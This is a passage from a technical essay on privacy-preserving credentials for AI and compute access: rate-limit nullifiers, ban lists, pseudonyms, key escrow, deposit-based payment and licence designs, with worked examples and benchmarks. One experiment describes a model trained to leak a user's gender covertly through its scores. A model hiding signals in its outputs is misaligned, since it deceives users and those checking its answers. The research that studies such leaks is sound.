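A customer who tries to overspend credits has the request refused but faces no other penalty. Rate-limit nullifiers add one. *Semaphore RLN, rate limiting nullifier* proposed them because an earlier system could limit how often members sent messages but couldn't punish anyone who broke the limit.

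Challani, Whitehat and colleagues, in *32/RLN-V1*, specify a version that allows one message per period. Each message comes with a point on a straight line,

y = k + a·x,

where k now stands for the member's secret. The number x is a hash of the message, and a is a hash of the secret, the period and the service. The member sends x and y, a nullifier made by hashing a, and a zero-knowledge proof that all of these are correct and that the secret belongs to a registered member.

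Take remainders mod 101, with k = 42 and a = 17. The laboratory sends a request whose hash is x = 5:

y = 42 + 17 × 5 = 127, which leaves 26.

The provider has the point (5, 26). Many lines pass through one point, and between them they allow every possible value of k, so the point alone doesn't reveal the secret. Now the laboratory breaks the limit with a second request whose hash is x = 9:

y = 42 + 17 × 9 = 195, which leaves 94.

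Both requests have the same nullifier, so the provider knows that the points lie on the same line. It calculates

a = (94 − 26) ÷ (9 − 5) = 68 ÷ 4 = 17

k = 26 − 17 × 5 = −59, which is 42 mod 101.

In the next period, the value *a* changes and the laboratory starts a new line, so points from different periods can't be combined this way. Sending exactly the same request twice is also safe, because it produces the same point and the provider discards the duplicate. But if an honest laboratory's software changes even one word when it retries a failed request, it exposes the laboratory's secret.

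With the secret, the provider can recompute the laboratory's commitment and have it removed from the register. The issuer can also identify the laboratory if it recorded the commitment with the laboratory's name. Some services also require a deposit, which a member loses if it cheats. A later version adds a counter to the hash, which gives each member a separate line for every message it may send in a period.

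Electisec's security review *Rate Limiting Nullifier* (2023) noted that the penalty doesn't grow with the amount of spam. A member willing to lose the secret can send a thousand extra messages for the same penalty as one, as long as the service accepts them.

For AI customers, the harm could be out of proportion to the offence. Anyone who knows k can recompute the laboratory's nullifiers for every earlier period and find its requests in any surviving logs, so one counting error could expose a year of unpublished research. Challani and colleagues allow services to delete the stored points when a period ends, but the laboratory has to trust the provider to do so. The older k-times scheme exposes less, because overuse reveals only sB, which was already public, and the laboratory's other visits stay hidden.

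A laboratory may also want to prevent a single employee from exceeding the limit on the laboratory's behalf. Gürel, Şen and Yayla (2026) propose a version in which a group shares one quota and one deposit, and no member can act alone.

### Banning a session without knowing the customer

A quota doesn't stop the laboratory from using its permitted questions to do something dangerous. Blacklistable credentials let the provider ban whoever was behind a session it objects to.

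In BLAC, a design from 2007, the customer leaves a ticket on every visit, made of a fresh random base b and the tag s × b, where s is the customer's secret. The provider puts the tickets from abusive sessions on a public list. On each later visit, the customer proves that it made none of the listed tickets.

Remainders mod 101 can again stand in for points. Suppose the vaccine laboratory's secret is 20, and the list contains a ticket with base 7 and tag 50. The laboratory's own tag for that base would be 20 × 7, which leaves 39. It subtracts 50 to get 90, then multiplies by a random number, say 3, to get 68. It sends 68 and proves in zero knowledge that it followed these steps with the secret in its credential. The provider accepts because the result isn't zero. If the laboratory had made the banned ticket, the tag on the list would be 39, so the result would be zero whatever random number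 it used.

Each ticket on the list has a different base, so the laboratory needs a separate proof for each one. With 10,000 banned sessions, it makes 10,000 of these small proofs on every visit, and the provider checks them all. The provider can't shorten the list by removing duplicate entries for the same customer, because it doesn't know whether fifty abusive sessions came from one customer or fifty.

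PEREA, published a year later by the same team, keeps the provider's work the same however long the ban list grows. The customer keeps a queue of its most recent tickets and uses a cryptographic accumulator to prove that none of them is banned. The provider therefore has to spot misuse before the ticket involved leaves the queue. If the queue holds fifty tickets and the customer visits twenty times a day, the provider has two and a half days to do so.

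Rosenberg presents a newer system, SNARKBlock, in which the provider's work grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so doubling a long list adds very little work. Customers can reuse their proofs about old entries without revealing the reuse. Providers can also combine their lists. This would help against a customer who moves from one AI company to the next, but a mistaken ban could also block an honest laboratory at each of those companies.

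All these bans depend on the issuer giving each laboratory only one secret. A banned laboratory could report a stolen laptop and ask for a new credential, and the issuer, which doesn't know about the ban, couldn't tell this from a real theft. The issuer could limit replacements, but this would somewhat harm laboratories that are just careless or unlucky.

ACT offers a simpler ban, since the provider can refuse to return a new token after an abusive request. The customer loses its remaining credits, but the provider can't recognize that customer when it applies for its next allowance. The provider also has to decide during the request, and Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* acknowledges that blocking someone over one request may be risky, because some attacks become visible only across many.

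### Misuse spread over many sessions

The main objection to unlinkable access is that it hides misuse spread across many requests. Someone could split a forbidden project into thirty questions that each look like ordinary coursework. If customers are perfectly unlinkable, the provider can't tell that the questions came from one person, so it can't read them together as it could with accounts.

The 2026 distillation campaigns involved many more requests. If those requests had been unlinkable, Anthropic couldn't have compared the fraudulent accounts or even counted the requests from each one.

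Quotas work well against bulk copying if the issuer is strict. At 1,000 questions per laboratory per week, the campaigns' 16 million exchanges would take all 400 credentialed laboratories forty weeks. But quotas don't stop the person with thirty questions, who stays far below the limit.

Some systems let providers penalize repeated suspicious behavior without linking a customer's sessions. Cloudflare suggests charging more credits for suspicious requests, so that a customer who makes many of them runs out sooner. In Rosenberg's zk-promises, the customer's device keeps a hidden record, such as a reputation score, and gives the provider a one-time "callback" on each visit, which the provider can use later to lower the score or impose a temporary ban. On the next visit, the customer proves in less than a second that its record is up to date and its score is high enough. This lets the provider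 act on misuse it discovers days later, but it still has to judge each session separately, so the score never falls if every question looks innocent on its own.

To see the pattern, the provider has to link some of the requests, and a scoped pseudonym lets it do so within set boundaries. The laboratory's software hashes its secret together with a scope, such as "this provider, December 2026", and proves in zero knowledge that it did so correctly. The resulting pseudonym stays the same all month and is unrelated to the one for January or for another provider. The rate-limit nullifier, which Challani and colleagues describe as a unique fingerprint of a user for one period and one application, already works this way.

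The choice of scope determines what the provider can notice and what the customer gives up:

- **One conversation.** The laboratory gives up almost nothing, because the provider reads the whole conversation anyway. A customer can avoid detection by starting a new one.
- **One day.** The provider can spot thirty related questions asked on a Tuesday but not one question a day for thirty days. It learns how busy each laboratory is.
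- **One provider, for as long as the credential lasts.** The provider sees a complete history, as it would with an ordinary account that had no name on it. If the laboratory once pastes in a draft listing its authors, it identifies every other request it has made there.
- **All providers.** The model company and the cloud company can connect questions about a project with the chips used for it. They could catch someone who divides the work between them, but they would also build the combined file that the anonymous route was supposed to prevent.

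For the vaccine laboratory, a pseudonym that lasts a month at one provider seems a reasonable compromise. Anthropic keeps Fable data for 30 days, so a monthly pseudonym would link roughly the requests Anthropic holds at any one time. A project that runs past the end of the month would still appear under two pseudonyms.

Enforcing bans also takes much less computation, because the provider only has to look up one tag instead of checking a proof about every banned session. However, the ban ends when the tag changes, so a provider that wants a permanent ban needs a permanent pseudonym or a blacklist as well.

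The customer's software has to check the scope, because two providers that agreed to use the same scope wording would receive the same tag and could merge their records. Challani and colleagues include a random identifier for each application in the hash for this reason. Without it, a member who sent one message in each of two applications could appear to have broken the limit, which would reveal the member's secret.

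A provider can't use scoped pseudonyms to tell that ten laboratories are working together, because each laboratory has its own secret. The provider would still have to look for shared payment methods, network addresses and timing, and a careful customer can hide some of those.

### Sealing the name inside each visit

After a serious incident, investigators may want a customer's name. Group signatures make this possible while hiding the name from the provider. Sako, Yonezawa and Teranishi describe a group signature in *Anonymous Authentication* as a way to authorise someone as a member of a group without identifying which member. Usually, a group manager can use a key to identify the signer. Identity escrow applies the same idea to logins.

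A designer can build unmasking from verifiable encryption. The laboratory encrypts its registration number with an authority's public key, attaches the result to its visit, and proves in zero knowledge that the encrypted number matches the one in its credential. Without that proof, the laboratory could encrypt arbitrary data and nobody would notice until an investigation.

Suppose the authority's secret key is 42, the laboratory's number is 30, and remainders mod 101 stand in for points, with 1 as the fixed public point. The public key is then also 42, which would be useless in practice but keeps the arithmetic short. The laboratory picks a random number, 10, and sends two values, 10 and 46, where 46 is the remainder of 30 + 10 × 42. The authority multiplies the first value by its key to get 16, then subtracts this from 46 to get 30. The laboratory picks a new random number on every visit,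 so the provider can't link two visits by their encrypted names.

One person with the key could identify anyone. To prevent this, the designers can split the key among several parties using the same kind of line as in the rate-limit nullifier, y = 42 + 17x. A court receives the point at x = 1, where y is 59, the biosafety body receives the point at x = 2, where y is 76, and a privacy regulator receives the point at x = 3, where y is 93. Any two of them can combine their points to find the line and therefore the key, but one point alone leaves every key possible. To require three parties, the designers would use a curve with an x² term instead of a line.

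The parties can recover the name without assembling the key. The court multiplies the laboratory's first value, 10, by its own share, 59, and gets 590, which leaves 85 when divided by 101. The biosafety body does the same with its share, 76, and gets 53. Doubling the court's result and subtracting the biosafety body's gives 117, which leaves 16, the number needed to recover the name. The parties can also generate the shares jointly, so that nobody ever has the whole key.

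Each party can refuse to help until a public log contains an entry with the date and the legal grounds. But the calculation leaves no trace, so with three parties and a threshold of two, any two dishonest parties could open a visit without logging it.

With escrow, investigators can easily find out who sent a particular request, as they wanted to in the ChatGPT warrant case. Finding everything a known laboratory asked is much harder, because the parties would have to open every visit in the log. Monthly pseudonyms would remove much of this protection, since opening one visit would reveal who sent a whole month of requests.

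### Who can act against a customer

| Design | Who can limit use | Who can ban | Who can identify the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-times authentication | Each provider, by publishing a limit | Each provider, in the dynamic version | Anyone with the provider's log, after overuse |
| ARC | The issuer, when it issues the credential | Nobody until the credential runs out, unless the provider adds a second token | Nobody |
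| Anonymous Credit Tokens | The provider, by issuing and pricing credits | The provider, by withholding the next token, until the customer gets a new allowance | Nobody |
| Rate-limit nullifier | The service, for each period | Whoever runs the register, after overuse | The issuer, after overuse, if it filed the commitment with a name |
| BLAC, PEREA, SNARKBlock | Needs a separate quota | Each provider, by listing a session | Nobody |
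| zk-promises | The provider, according to the hidden record | The provider, by using a callback | Nobody |
| Scoped pseudonym | The provider, within the scope | The provider, until the tag changes | Nobody from the tag alone |
| Group signature or escrow with one key | Needs a separate quota | The issuer, after an opening | The key holder, at any time |
| Escrow with a split key | Needs a separate quota | The issuer, after an opening | Any group of parties that reaches the threshold |

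"Nobody" refers only to the cryptography used as intended, and not to other clues such as payment cards or the content of questions.

### The case against keeping an unmasking key

Teranishi and colleagues object that the authorities in group signature and escrow schemes have an "unnecessary ability to trace any user". In their own scheme, users lose anonymity only if they exceed the limit, and this is enforced mathematically. Key holders in an escrow scheme can unmask any visitor, whether a critic or a bomb-maker, and are restrained only by their promise to follow the rules.

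The rule can also change after the customer has relied on it. A laboratory might use a model in 2026 under a promise that only a court investigating a biological attack could learn its name. A later government could extend the rule to export offences or to research it dislikes, and the same key would reveal who used the model in 2026. Critics therefore regard any such key as a potential surveillance tool, even if its present holders are honest.

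Splitting the key protects well against theft, bribery and rogue employees, because no party can open anything alone. It protects less well against governments, because if the court, the biosafety body and the regulator are all in one country, one law can compel all three and forbid them to use the public log. Parties in different countries would be harder to compel, but they might also refuse a justified request or take weeks to answer it. Raising the threshold also makes justified requests easier to block, because fewer refusals or lost shares are enough to prevent every opening.

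The parties could also limit how far back an opening can reach by creating a new key every three months and destroying the old shares after a year. If an opening requires two of the three shares, at least two parties have to destroy theirs for this to work, and the public can't verify that they did.

No threshold protects against a quantum computer if the encryption uses ordinary elliptic curves. An attacker could compute the whole decryption key from the public key and decrypt the name stored with every visit, without help from any of the parties. Adding an encrypted name therefore gives up the permanent anonymity that a BBS proof alone would have given the laboratory. Post-quantum encryption would reduce the risk, but the laboratory's anonymity would still depend on nobody ever breaking that encryption.

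Providers can enforce quotas and bans without an unmasking key. The case for a key is strongest where a single misuse could kill many people and a ban would come too late, as with the most capable biology models. Those models might have a few hundred vetted customers, most of whom would probably accept the risk of being unmasked in return for access. For a general chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, a key would put far more people's private questions at risk to identify a small number of offenders.

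## Designs proposed for AI models and computing power

Most anonymous schemes designed for AI let a customer prove that someone has paid for a request, which may be enough for an ordinary chatbot. The vaccine laboratory would also have to prove to a biology provider that it is a real, licensed laboratory, and only a few designs support that kind of proof. Some of these designs already run as software, while others are still only proposals.

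### Paying from a deposit

In 2026 Crapis and Buterin, in *ZK API Usage Credits*, proposed that customers pay for AI requests from a deposit without revealing whose deposit it is. The customer picks a secret number k and sends a deposit D and a hash of k to a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds funds and releases them by fixed rules. The contract adds the hash to a public tree of members.

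Nobody knows in advance how long a model's answer will be, so nobody knows what it will cost. Each request therefore reserves a fixed maximum, Cmax, and the provider later signs a refund for whatever the answer didn't use. The customer numbers its requests 0, 1, 2 and so on, and this number, i, is the ticket index. With every request, the customer proves in zero knowledge that it is a member, that its refunds carry the provider's signature and add up to R, and that

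(i + 1) · Cmax ≤ D + R.

The left side is what the customer would have spent by now if every request had cost the maximum. The right side is the deposit plus everything the provider has given back. The provider does not see i or R.

Suppose the vaccine laboratory deposits $100, the maximum is $5 and each answer really costs 20 cents.

1. For the first request, i is 0, and $5 is less than $100.
2. The laboratory can send 20 requests before any refund arrives, because 20 × 5 = 100. A 21st would need $105.
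3. Each answer brings a refund of $4.80. After 20 answers, R is $96 and the right side is $196. That covers 39 requests in total, so the laboratory can send 19 more.
4. The last request it can afford is the 476th, when both sides equal $2,380. It has then spent $95.20, and the remaining $4.80 is too little to reserve for another request.

A customer who uses the same ticket index for two different requests reveals k, by the same straight-line method as in the rate-limit nullifier. In this design, anyone who learns k can also claim the deposit.

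This penalty has a loophole. Each collection takes a blockchain transaction, so the provider collects its money only periodically, perhaps after every ten requests. In the later discussion of *ZK API Usage Credits*, one commenter described a customer who makes nine requests, deliberately reuses a ticket and then races to claim their own deposit before the provider does. Another had suggested locking forfeited deposits for a while so that the provider could file a claim.

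The proposal also covers customers who pay for every request but break the provider's rules, for example by asking how to build a weapon. Customers put up a second stake, S, which the provider can destroy but not keep, so it doesn't profit from a false accusation. The contract records the nullifier of the offending request, and outsiders can count how often a provider destroys stakes. But a provider that wants to harm a customer can still destroy the stake, and it doesn't have to post evidence. Crapis and Buterin also don't explain how the contract would find the right stake to destroy, since it receives only the nullifier, which nobody is supposed to be able to match to a depositor.

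### A flaw in the running total

With every request, the laboratory's list of signed refunds gets longer and proving their sum takes more work. Crapis and Buterin proposed an alternative in which the laboratory keeps a single commitment to its total refunds. The commitment is homomorphic, meaning the provider can add a refund to the total without seeing the total.

In the first version, the laboratory sent the commitment to the provider with each request. The provider had signed that value at the end of the previous request, so it could link the two requests. A former machine-learning engineer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, noticed this and wrote a simulation that recovered each customer's whole chain of requests from the provider's log.

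In a small example that uses remainders mod 101, the commitment is 7 times the total plus 11 times a random number. If the total is 4 and the random number is 9, the commitment is 127, which leaves 26. A provider that signs 26 and later receives 26 knows that the same customer is back. The laboratory should therefore change the random number before each request. If it adds 5, the commitment becomes 7 × 4 + 11 × 14 = 182, which leaves 81. It sends 81 and proves in zero knowledge that this hides the same total as some value the provider has signed. To add a refund of 3, the provider adds 7 × 3 = 21 and gets 102, which leaves 1, a valid commitment to the new total of 7.

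Crapis and Buterin added this step to their specification. They also removed parallel requests from this version for now, because the laboratory has to wait for each answer to get an up-to-date total.

The engineer had a second objection, which is harder to address. A provider can see each answer's length and how quickly the model produces it, and could use these to group requests. The engineer proposed selling answers in a few fixed sizes at flat prices, so that many requests look alike on the bill. This would also stop a provider from paying refunds that are too small, which an anonymous customer can't dispute without giving up anonymity. The engineer estimated that customers would waste 20–40% of what they paid. Buterin thought the extra cost would be closer to a hundredfold, because a request may need a $5 reserve but cost about a cent on average. They disagree about how well customers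 can predict the length of an answer, and neither offers measurements.

Buterin accepted that the credits are not enough by themselves. Customers would probably also need a mixnet, which shuffles messages from many senders to hide where each came from, and a small model on their own computer to remove identifying details from prompts. But Buterin argued in the *ZK API Usage Credits* discussion that even if content and timing linked 80% of a customer's requests, the other 20% would still be anonymous.

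Anyone can see which blockchain address paid the deposit into the contract, and a currency exchange may know who owns that address. If a new member starts sending requests minutes after a deposit, the timing may link the requests to the deposit. Developers at the blockchain project Zeko have built a demonstration of most of the proposal, but they left out rate limiting and the loss of the deposit, so it doesn't test what happens when a customer cheats.

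### Open Anonymity's unlinkable inference

Ken Liu and Erik Chi, PhD students at Stanford and the University of Michigan, published an essay on "unlinkable inference" in February 2026. Inference means running a model to get an answer. In an interview with Brave, *Your AI Chats Aren’t Private (And How “Unlinkable Inference” Can Help)*, Liu explains that whoever runs the model should be unable to link a person's queries to each other or to the person. The students have a working chat program, which they and their advisers use daily. Their university was paying for the answers at the time of the interview.

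The Open Anonymity Project's *Open Anonymity Station* describes how a customer gets access:

1. The customer obtains tickets with blind signatures, so the issuer can't recognise them later.
2. The customer presents tickets to a "station", a server that anyone can set up.
3. The station checks the tickets and obtains a short-lived access key from OpenRouter, a company that forwards requests to many different models.
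4. The customer's browser uses the key to send prompts without passing them through the station.

Each chat session uses a new key, so the provider can link messages within a session but not across sessions. According to the Open Anonymity Project's *oa-chat*, an observer can't tell whether 100 requests came from 100 people or from one. The project doesn't claim to hide prompts from the model provider. Liu says in the interview that unlinkable inference helps with a question about where to get antidepressants in Palo Alto, which is sensitive only if the provider knows who is asking. Liu's other example is a prompt that contains the user's CV, which identifies them anyway. The customer's network address needs separate protection, because the browser contacts OpenRouter directly.

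The station's operator holds the OpenRouter account, so an AI company that checks its customers may not know who uses the station, as with the relays that Wu and colleagues tested. If OpenRouter closed the account because of one person's misuse, everyone who relied on that station would lose access. OpenAI forbids Daybreak members to pass on their access, so a station couldn't offer that programme's models even if its operator qualified for them.

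### Other ways to prove payment

Mao, Liao and Liu (2024) use partially blind signatures, in which the signer can read one agreed part of a message but not the rest. For subscriptions, the readable part can limit the period of use, and the customer can make unlimited requests until it ends. Customers who pay per request use a different procedure. As with the header of a BBS credential, too precise a date in the readable part would make customers identifiable.

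A proposed addition to web browsers, which works much like Anonymous Credit Tokens, would have the browser itself buy, store and spend anonymous credits. The main advantage is that a website's own code never handles the tokens, so it has fewer chances to leak or mark them. However, browser makers would have to adopt the proposal.

*LLM Tor* is open-source software for a proxy that sells single-use tokens with blind signatures. Customers connect through Tor, a network that hides their addresses, and the proxy has every prompt moderated before forwarding it. This partly protects the model company against misuse, but the proxy has to read the prompts. In November 2025, a user of Venice, an AI provider that emphasises privacy, asked it to support payment with blind signatures. The request, *rsa blind signature authorisations*, has the status "Backlog".

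Under all of these designs, a provider learns nothing about the customer except that someone has paid. A sanctioned company with a working card could buy the same tokens as the vaccine laboratory. A provider could sell tokens only to customers it has vetted, but the tokens would then reflect only that provider's decision and contain nothing that another provider could check.

### Personhood credentials

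In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose a credential that certifies only that its holder is a real person who has not already received one from the same issuer. The 32 authors come from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and other organisations. They argue for this kind of credential in general, without advocating a particular system.

In one proposed design, the issuer keeps a public list of keys and lets each person add exactly one. The holder proves in zero knowledge that they have the private key for some entry on the list. Their software also uses the credential and the service's name to compute a nullifier, which acts as a pseudonym specific to that service. The service can therefore limit each person to a fixed number of accounts, such as one or three, and a banned person can't simply open another.

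Requiring a personhood credential for each account would have made it harder to distill Anthropic's models. The operators of the 24,000 fraudulent accounts would have needed 24,000 credentials. If three issuers had been accepted, 8,000 willing people could have supplied them by each getting one credential from every issuer. *Clear Human Web* (2026), a related proposal for websites, warns that such limits depend on what an identity costs and who will sell one, and that earlier systems have a discouraging record. Adler and colleagues suggest requiring people to renew their credentials regularly, which would make lending and theft less useful, but a person can still let someone else, or an AI agent, use their account.

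The issuer can record that someone has enrolled with a given ID number without recording which credential they received. But if that person loses their phone, the issuer won't know which key to cancel. Adler and colleagues let each issuer choose between privacy and easier recovery, and note that short expiry dates reduce the harm.

A personhood credential would prove that the vaccine laboratory's director is human, but not that the laboratory has a licence, and nine staff members could obtain nine credentials. The credential is useful as part of a vetting scheme because it prevents duplicates, and a second credential can carry the other facts.

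### Credentials inferred from private documents

An issuer normally signs facts that its staff have read in the applicant's documents. In *πCreds*, Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026) use a language model to read the documents instead. The customer sends encrypted login details to a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that is meant to keep even the machine's operator from reading the data. The program fetches documents from approved websites, such as a bank or an email service. The model uses them to answer a published question, and the program signs the answer. Whoever accepts the credential sees the question, the answer and the sources, but not the documents.

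The vaccine laboratory could in principle use this to prove that its emails, orders and grant records are consistent with approved vaccine research. A human reviewer could check that, but no fixed formula could. Breckenridge and colleagues built a prototype for financial, health, email and code sources, and report that nobody has deployed such a credential at scale.

They also tested whether a customer could cheat. A small model read lists of 20 real Amazon purchases, worth $550 on average, and scored the buyer's knowledge of electronics out of ten. Three leading models supplied the reference scores. Without an attack, the small model was off by 0.45 points on average. A simulated cheat then added purchases chosen to mislead it. Spending $20 raised the average error to 1.24 points, and spending $100 raised it to 1.75. Having to buy real products is an obstacle, but $20 is very little to pay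 for access to a dangerous model. Larger models may be harder to fool, but more sophisticated attacks may also work better than this fairly simple one.

A second experiment tested whether the model's answer could leak private information. Whoever chooses the model could train it to hide a private fact in the answer, for example by making a score end in 0 for women and 5 for men. When the researchers allowed scores to move by at most five points out of 100, this method revealed the buyer's gender correctly only 55–65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They expect much larger leaks if the model also writes an explanation, because free text has far more room for hidden signals.

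Even a model that works correctly can rely only on what the documents claim. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that software of this kind can show that a weather report came from a particular website but not that it rained. A front company could spend a year creating plausible emails. The customer also has to trust the hardware, whose security researchers have broken in several ways, and the prototype relies on Google to confirm which program is running. If an attacker compromises the machine even briefly, the false credentials it signs stay valid afterwards. The design covers only how a customer gets a credential. To show it anonymously, the customer would need another system, such as Rosenberg's zk-creds.

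### A compute licence assembled from these parts

The parts described so far could form a licence for renting chips. The following version is an illustration and not an existing scheme.

1. A licensing office examines a company's owners. It signs a credential that contains the ultimate parent's country, a licence class, a cap on computing for each quarter and an expiry date, along with a commitment to the company's secret.
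2. The company approaches cloud A. It proves that its parent's country is not on the restricted list, that its licence class is high enough and that the credential is still valid.
3. It pays for its use of the cap in units. Suppose the cap is 500 units, each worth 100 chip-hours. For each unit, the company's software hashes its secret, the quarter and an unused number from 0 to 499, and proves that it did so correctly. The result is a nullifier.
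4. Cloud A looks up the nullifiers in a register that all the clouds share. If they are new, it adds them and starts the job.

Because chips differ in speed, the office could weight the units by total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip computing power in US export rules.

In the sketch by Adler and colleagues, the nullifier depends on the service, so each service counts separately. In this design, every cloud uses the same scope. If the company spends 300 units at cloud A and 150 at cloud B, it has 50 left. If it then asks cloud C for 80, at least 30 of its nullifiers will already be in the register, and cloud C will refuse. Different numbers produce unrelated nullifiers, so nobody can tell from the register that the first 300 and the next 150 came from the same company.

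The proofs in steps 2 and 3 are the most reliable part. Everything around them depends on someone's honesty or competence.

The licensing office has to identify the ultimate parent and give the whole group one secret. If it treats each subsidiary as a separate customer, a parent with ten subsidiaries gets 5,000 units. A group can also exceed its limit if two offices license it without telling each other.

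The clouds have to count honestly, even though they earn more by selling more chip time. A cloud could run a job and register only half the units. Auditors could compare the number of registered nullifiers with the cloud's records of chip and electricity use, without needing any customer's name.

Refunds are a bigger problem here than in Crapis and Buterin's design, where a provider that refunds too much loses money. If a job crashes halfway, the company will want its unused units back, and the cloud could sign a refund. But the cloud loses nothing by refunding too many units, and it benefits because the customer can keep renting. The register would therefore also have to record refunds, and auditors would have to check them.

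The register's keeper could delete nullifiers to help a favoured company, which is a reason to publish the register in a form outsiders can copy and compare. The register also has to respond immediately, or two clouds might accept the same nullifier at the same moment. If it goes offline, the clouds must either stop selling or risk selling more than the caps allow.

A licensed company could also run someone else's program. The credential shows that the office approved the company, but not whose model the chips are training. Detecting this would require checking the job itself in some way, which would reduce the customer's privacy.

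Finally, the size of an order can identify the buyer. Many small laboratories rent a few dozen chips, but perhaps only a handful of firms would ever rent 50,000 at once. This licence would therefore give the least anonymity to the largest customers, which are the ones governments most want to watch. Some people may see that as an advantage, but large AI developers shouldn't expect to stay anonymous.

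### Who should issue the credential

A state is the natural issuer for the compute licence because it can demand ownership records and punish false answers. But it can also have political reasons to refuse someone. Adler and colleagues warn that a hostile government could suppress dissent by limiting who gets credentials. *Clear Human Web* points out that a state issuer would also see when each person collects new tokens.

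A professional body, such as a biosafety association, is better placed to judge whether a laboratory's work makes sense, but its members may compete with the applicant, and it may be slow to recognise unusual laboratories. An identity company such as Persona already operates in many countries and could start quickly, but it is better at checking passports than research plans. If AI companies pay it, it will tend to put their interests first.

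The AI provider could issue the credential itself. It already vets customers and would trust its own signature. But customers would have to show a passport to the company they want to stay anonymous from, and other providers might not accept the credential. The anonymity set would also include only the customers that provider had vetted.

In *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a small user study, members of the public also disagreed about whether there should be one issuer or several. Three participants preferred a single issuer, and one of them suggested the government. Three others wanted several issuers so that each could notice misuse by another.

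For the vaccine laboratory, it seems best for a biosafety body to issue the biology credential and a state office to issue the compute licence. The two decisions require different expertise, and separating them prevents either issuer from blocking both kinds of access.

### The power to refuse

Anonymity doesn't limit an issuer's power to refuse a laboratory, because the issuer sees the laboratory's name and documents and makes its decision before the anonymity begins. Unlinkability is valuable because it prevents the issuer from punishing the laboratory for questions it later asks a model, but the issuer can still refuse a credential because the laboratory's director criticised a minister in a newspaper. A provider that relies on this issuer never hears from the refused laboratory, so it has no refusal of its own to explain.

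An issuer may also decide which services can use its credentials, and large providers decide which issuers to accept. *The Decentralisation Paradox in Digital Identity* (2026) argues that decentralisation redistributes the centres of power without removing them.

Adler and colleagues' main answer is to have several issuers, so that a person rejected by one can apply to another. This works well for personhood, where a service can tolerate a few accounts per person. It works less well for a compute cap, since a person with credentials from three independent issuers could use three times the cap. Issuers could prevent this by comparing applicants, but a shared list would recreate much of the central record that having several issuers was meant to avoid, and it might let one issuer's rejection influence the others. Dangerous applicants would also look for the most lenient issuer, so providers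 would need a minimum standard for issuers.

Another option is to hide which issuer signed the credential. The customer proves that the signature came from one of, say, five accepted issuers without revealing which. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) designed single-use tokens for customer checks that hide the issuer both when the customer obtains a token and when they use it. A provider then can't treat customers of one issuer or one country worse than the rest. But if one of the five issuers is found to have sold credentials, the provider can't tell which credentials are bad, and may have to reject those from all five until that issuer revokes the ones it sold. Issuer hiding is also some way from general use. TS13, an EU technical specification, leaves it out of scope, according to *Clear Human Web*.

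Neither measure helps a laboratory that every issuer turns down, so laboratories also need a right of appeal. An appeal doesn't threaten anyone's anonymity, because the issuer already knows who the applicant is. The laboratory needs written reasons, a reviewer outside the issuer who can order the issuer to sign the credential, and a deadline, without which an issuer can reject an applicant by never answering.

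An anonymous customer who loses access or a stake because of one request is in a harder position, but could still appeal without giving a name. The customer could prove in zero knowledge that it knows the secret behind the nullifier on that request, and then argue that the request was legitimate. The provider has already read the request, so the customer would reveal little more than the explanation. However, a convincing explanation might identify a laboratory that works on an unusual virus.

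## Speed tests and systems in public use

An anonymous check has to run on a phone or computer the customer already owns and finish before the customer loses patience. Researchers have mostly timed proofs of one simple statement, that the holder is over 18, so their results are only a rough guide to the longer statement a vaccine laboratory would have to prove.

### Measured times

In *zk-creds*, Rosenberg, White and colleagues built an age check for online videos that works with unmodified US passports. The holder's software reads the signed data on the passport's chip, converts it once into a new credential, and uses that credential for every later proof.

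*Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA* (Frigo and shelat, 2024) describes a system that proves a mobile driving licence has a valid ECDSA signature without the conversion. Google has released the system as Longfellow. ECDSA is the elliptic-curve signature scheme that most phones and government systems already use.

*Crescent* (Paquin, Policharla and Zaverucha, 2024) describes Microsoft's approach. The software makes one slow proof when the credential arrives, then mixes fresh random numbers into that proof each time the user shows the credential.

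*crescent longfellow showdown* (eid-privacy, 2025) compares the Google and Microsoft systems. Lehmann (2026), in *EUDI Wallet & Anonymous Credentials*, estimates the performance of three digital identity wallet designs and labels the numbers rough guesses.

| System | Device | Statement proved | One-off preparation | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zk-creds (Rosenberg and colleagues) | Desktop, 2021 Intel i9 | Over 18, passport unexpired, credential not shared | 1.97 s | 143 ms, or 602 ms with a fresh list check | About 1 KB in similar tests | 5 ms |
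| Longfellow (Frigo and shelat) | Pixel 6 Pro phone | "Over 18" on an unexpired mobile licence held on this phone | None | 1.17 s | 291 KB for a shorter test document | 0.68 s |
| Crescent, work login (Paquin and colleagues) | Workstation, 2017 Intel Xeon | Employer's email domain | 19.2 s | 28.5 ms | 987 bytes | 11.7 ms |
| Crescent, mobile licence (Paquin and colleagues) | Same workstation | Over 18, licence unexpired | 149.7 s | 42.7 ms | 1,727 bytes | 18.5 ms |
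| Crescent with a device check (eid-privacy) | Not stated | Valid credential held on this device | About 30 s | About 1 s | Up to 15 KB | Under 1 s |
| Plain BBS (Frigo and shelat) | Desktop | 3 of 100 signed attributes | None | 10.2 ms | Not given | 8 ms |
| BBS with a new kind of phone chip (Lehmann, estimate) | Not stated | Chosen attributes, held on this device | Not given | About 10 ms | 1 KB | Not given |
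| BBS with today's phone chips (Lehmann, estimate) | Not stated | Same | Not given | About 400 ms | About 175 KB | Not given |
| ECDSA throughout (Lehmann, estimate) | Not stated | Same | Not given | About 400 ms | About 300 KB | Not given |

The times in these rows aren't directly comparable. Crescent's 42.7 milliseconds was measured on a workstation after two and a half minutes of preparation, while Longfellow's 1.17 seconds was measured on a phone with no preparation. Inefficient generated code accounted for most of Crescent's preparation time for the licence, and Paquin and colleagues expected to cut the total to about 35 seconds.

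Longfellow's speed depends on proving the signature check and the document's hash separately. The signature check uses remainders after division by a large prime. Hashing shuffles individual bits, and proofs about it are almost ten times faster in a number system built for bits. Longfellow adds a small test that both proofs used the same hidden values, because otherwise a cheat could hash one document and check the signature on another.

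A proof of one ECDSA signature took only 80 milliseconds on the phone, although cryptographers had long regarded ECDSA as the obstacle. Hashing the licence takes the most time because the format is long. With a compact 183-byte test document, the whole proof took 470 milliseconds. Lehmann's estimate of 400 milliseconds is closer to this result than to the time for a real licence.

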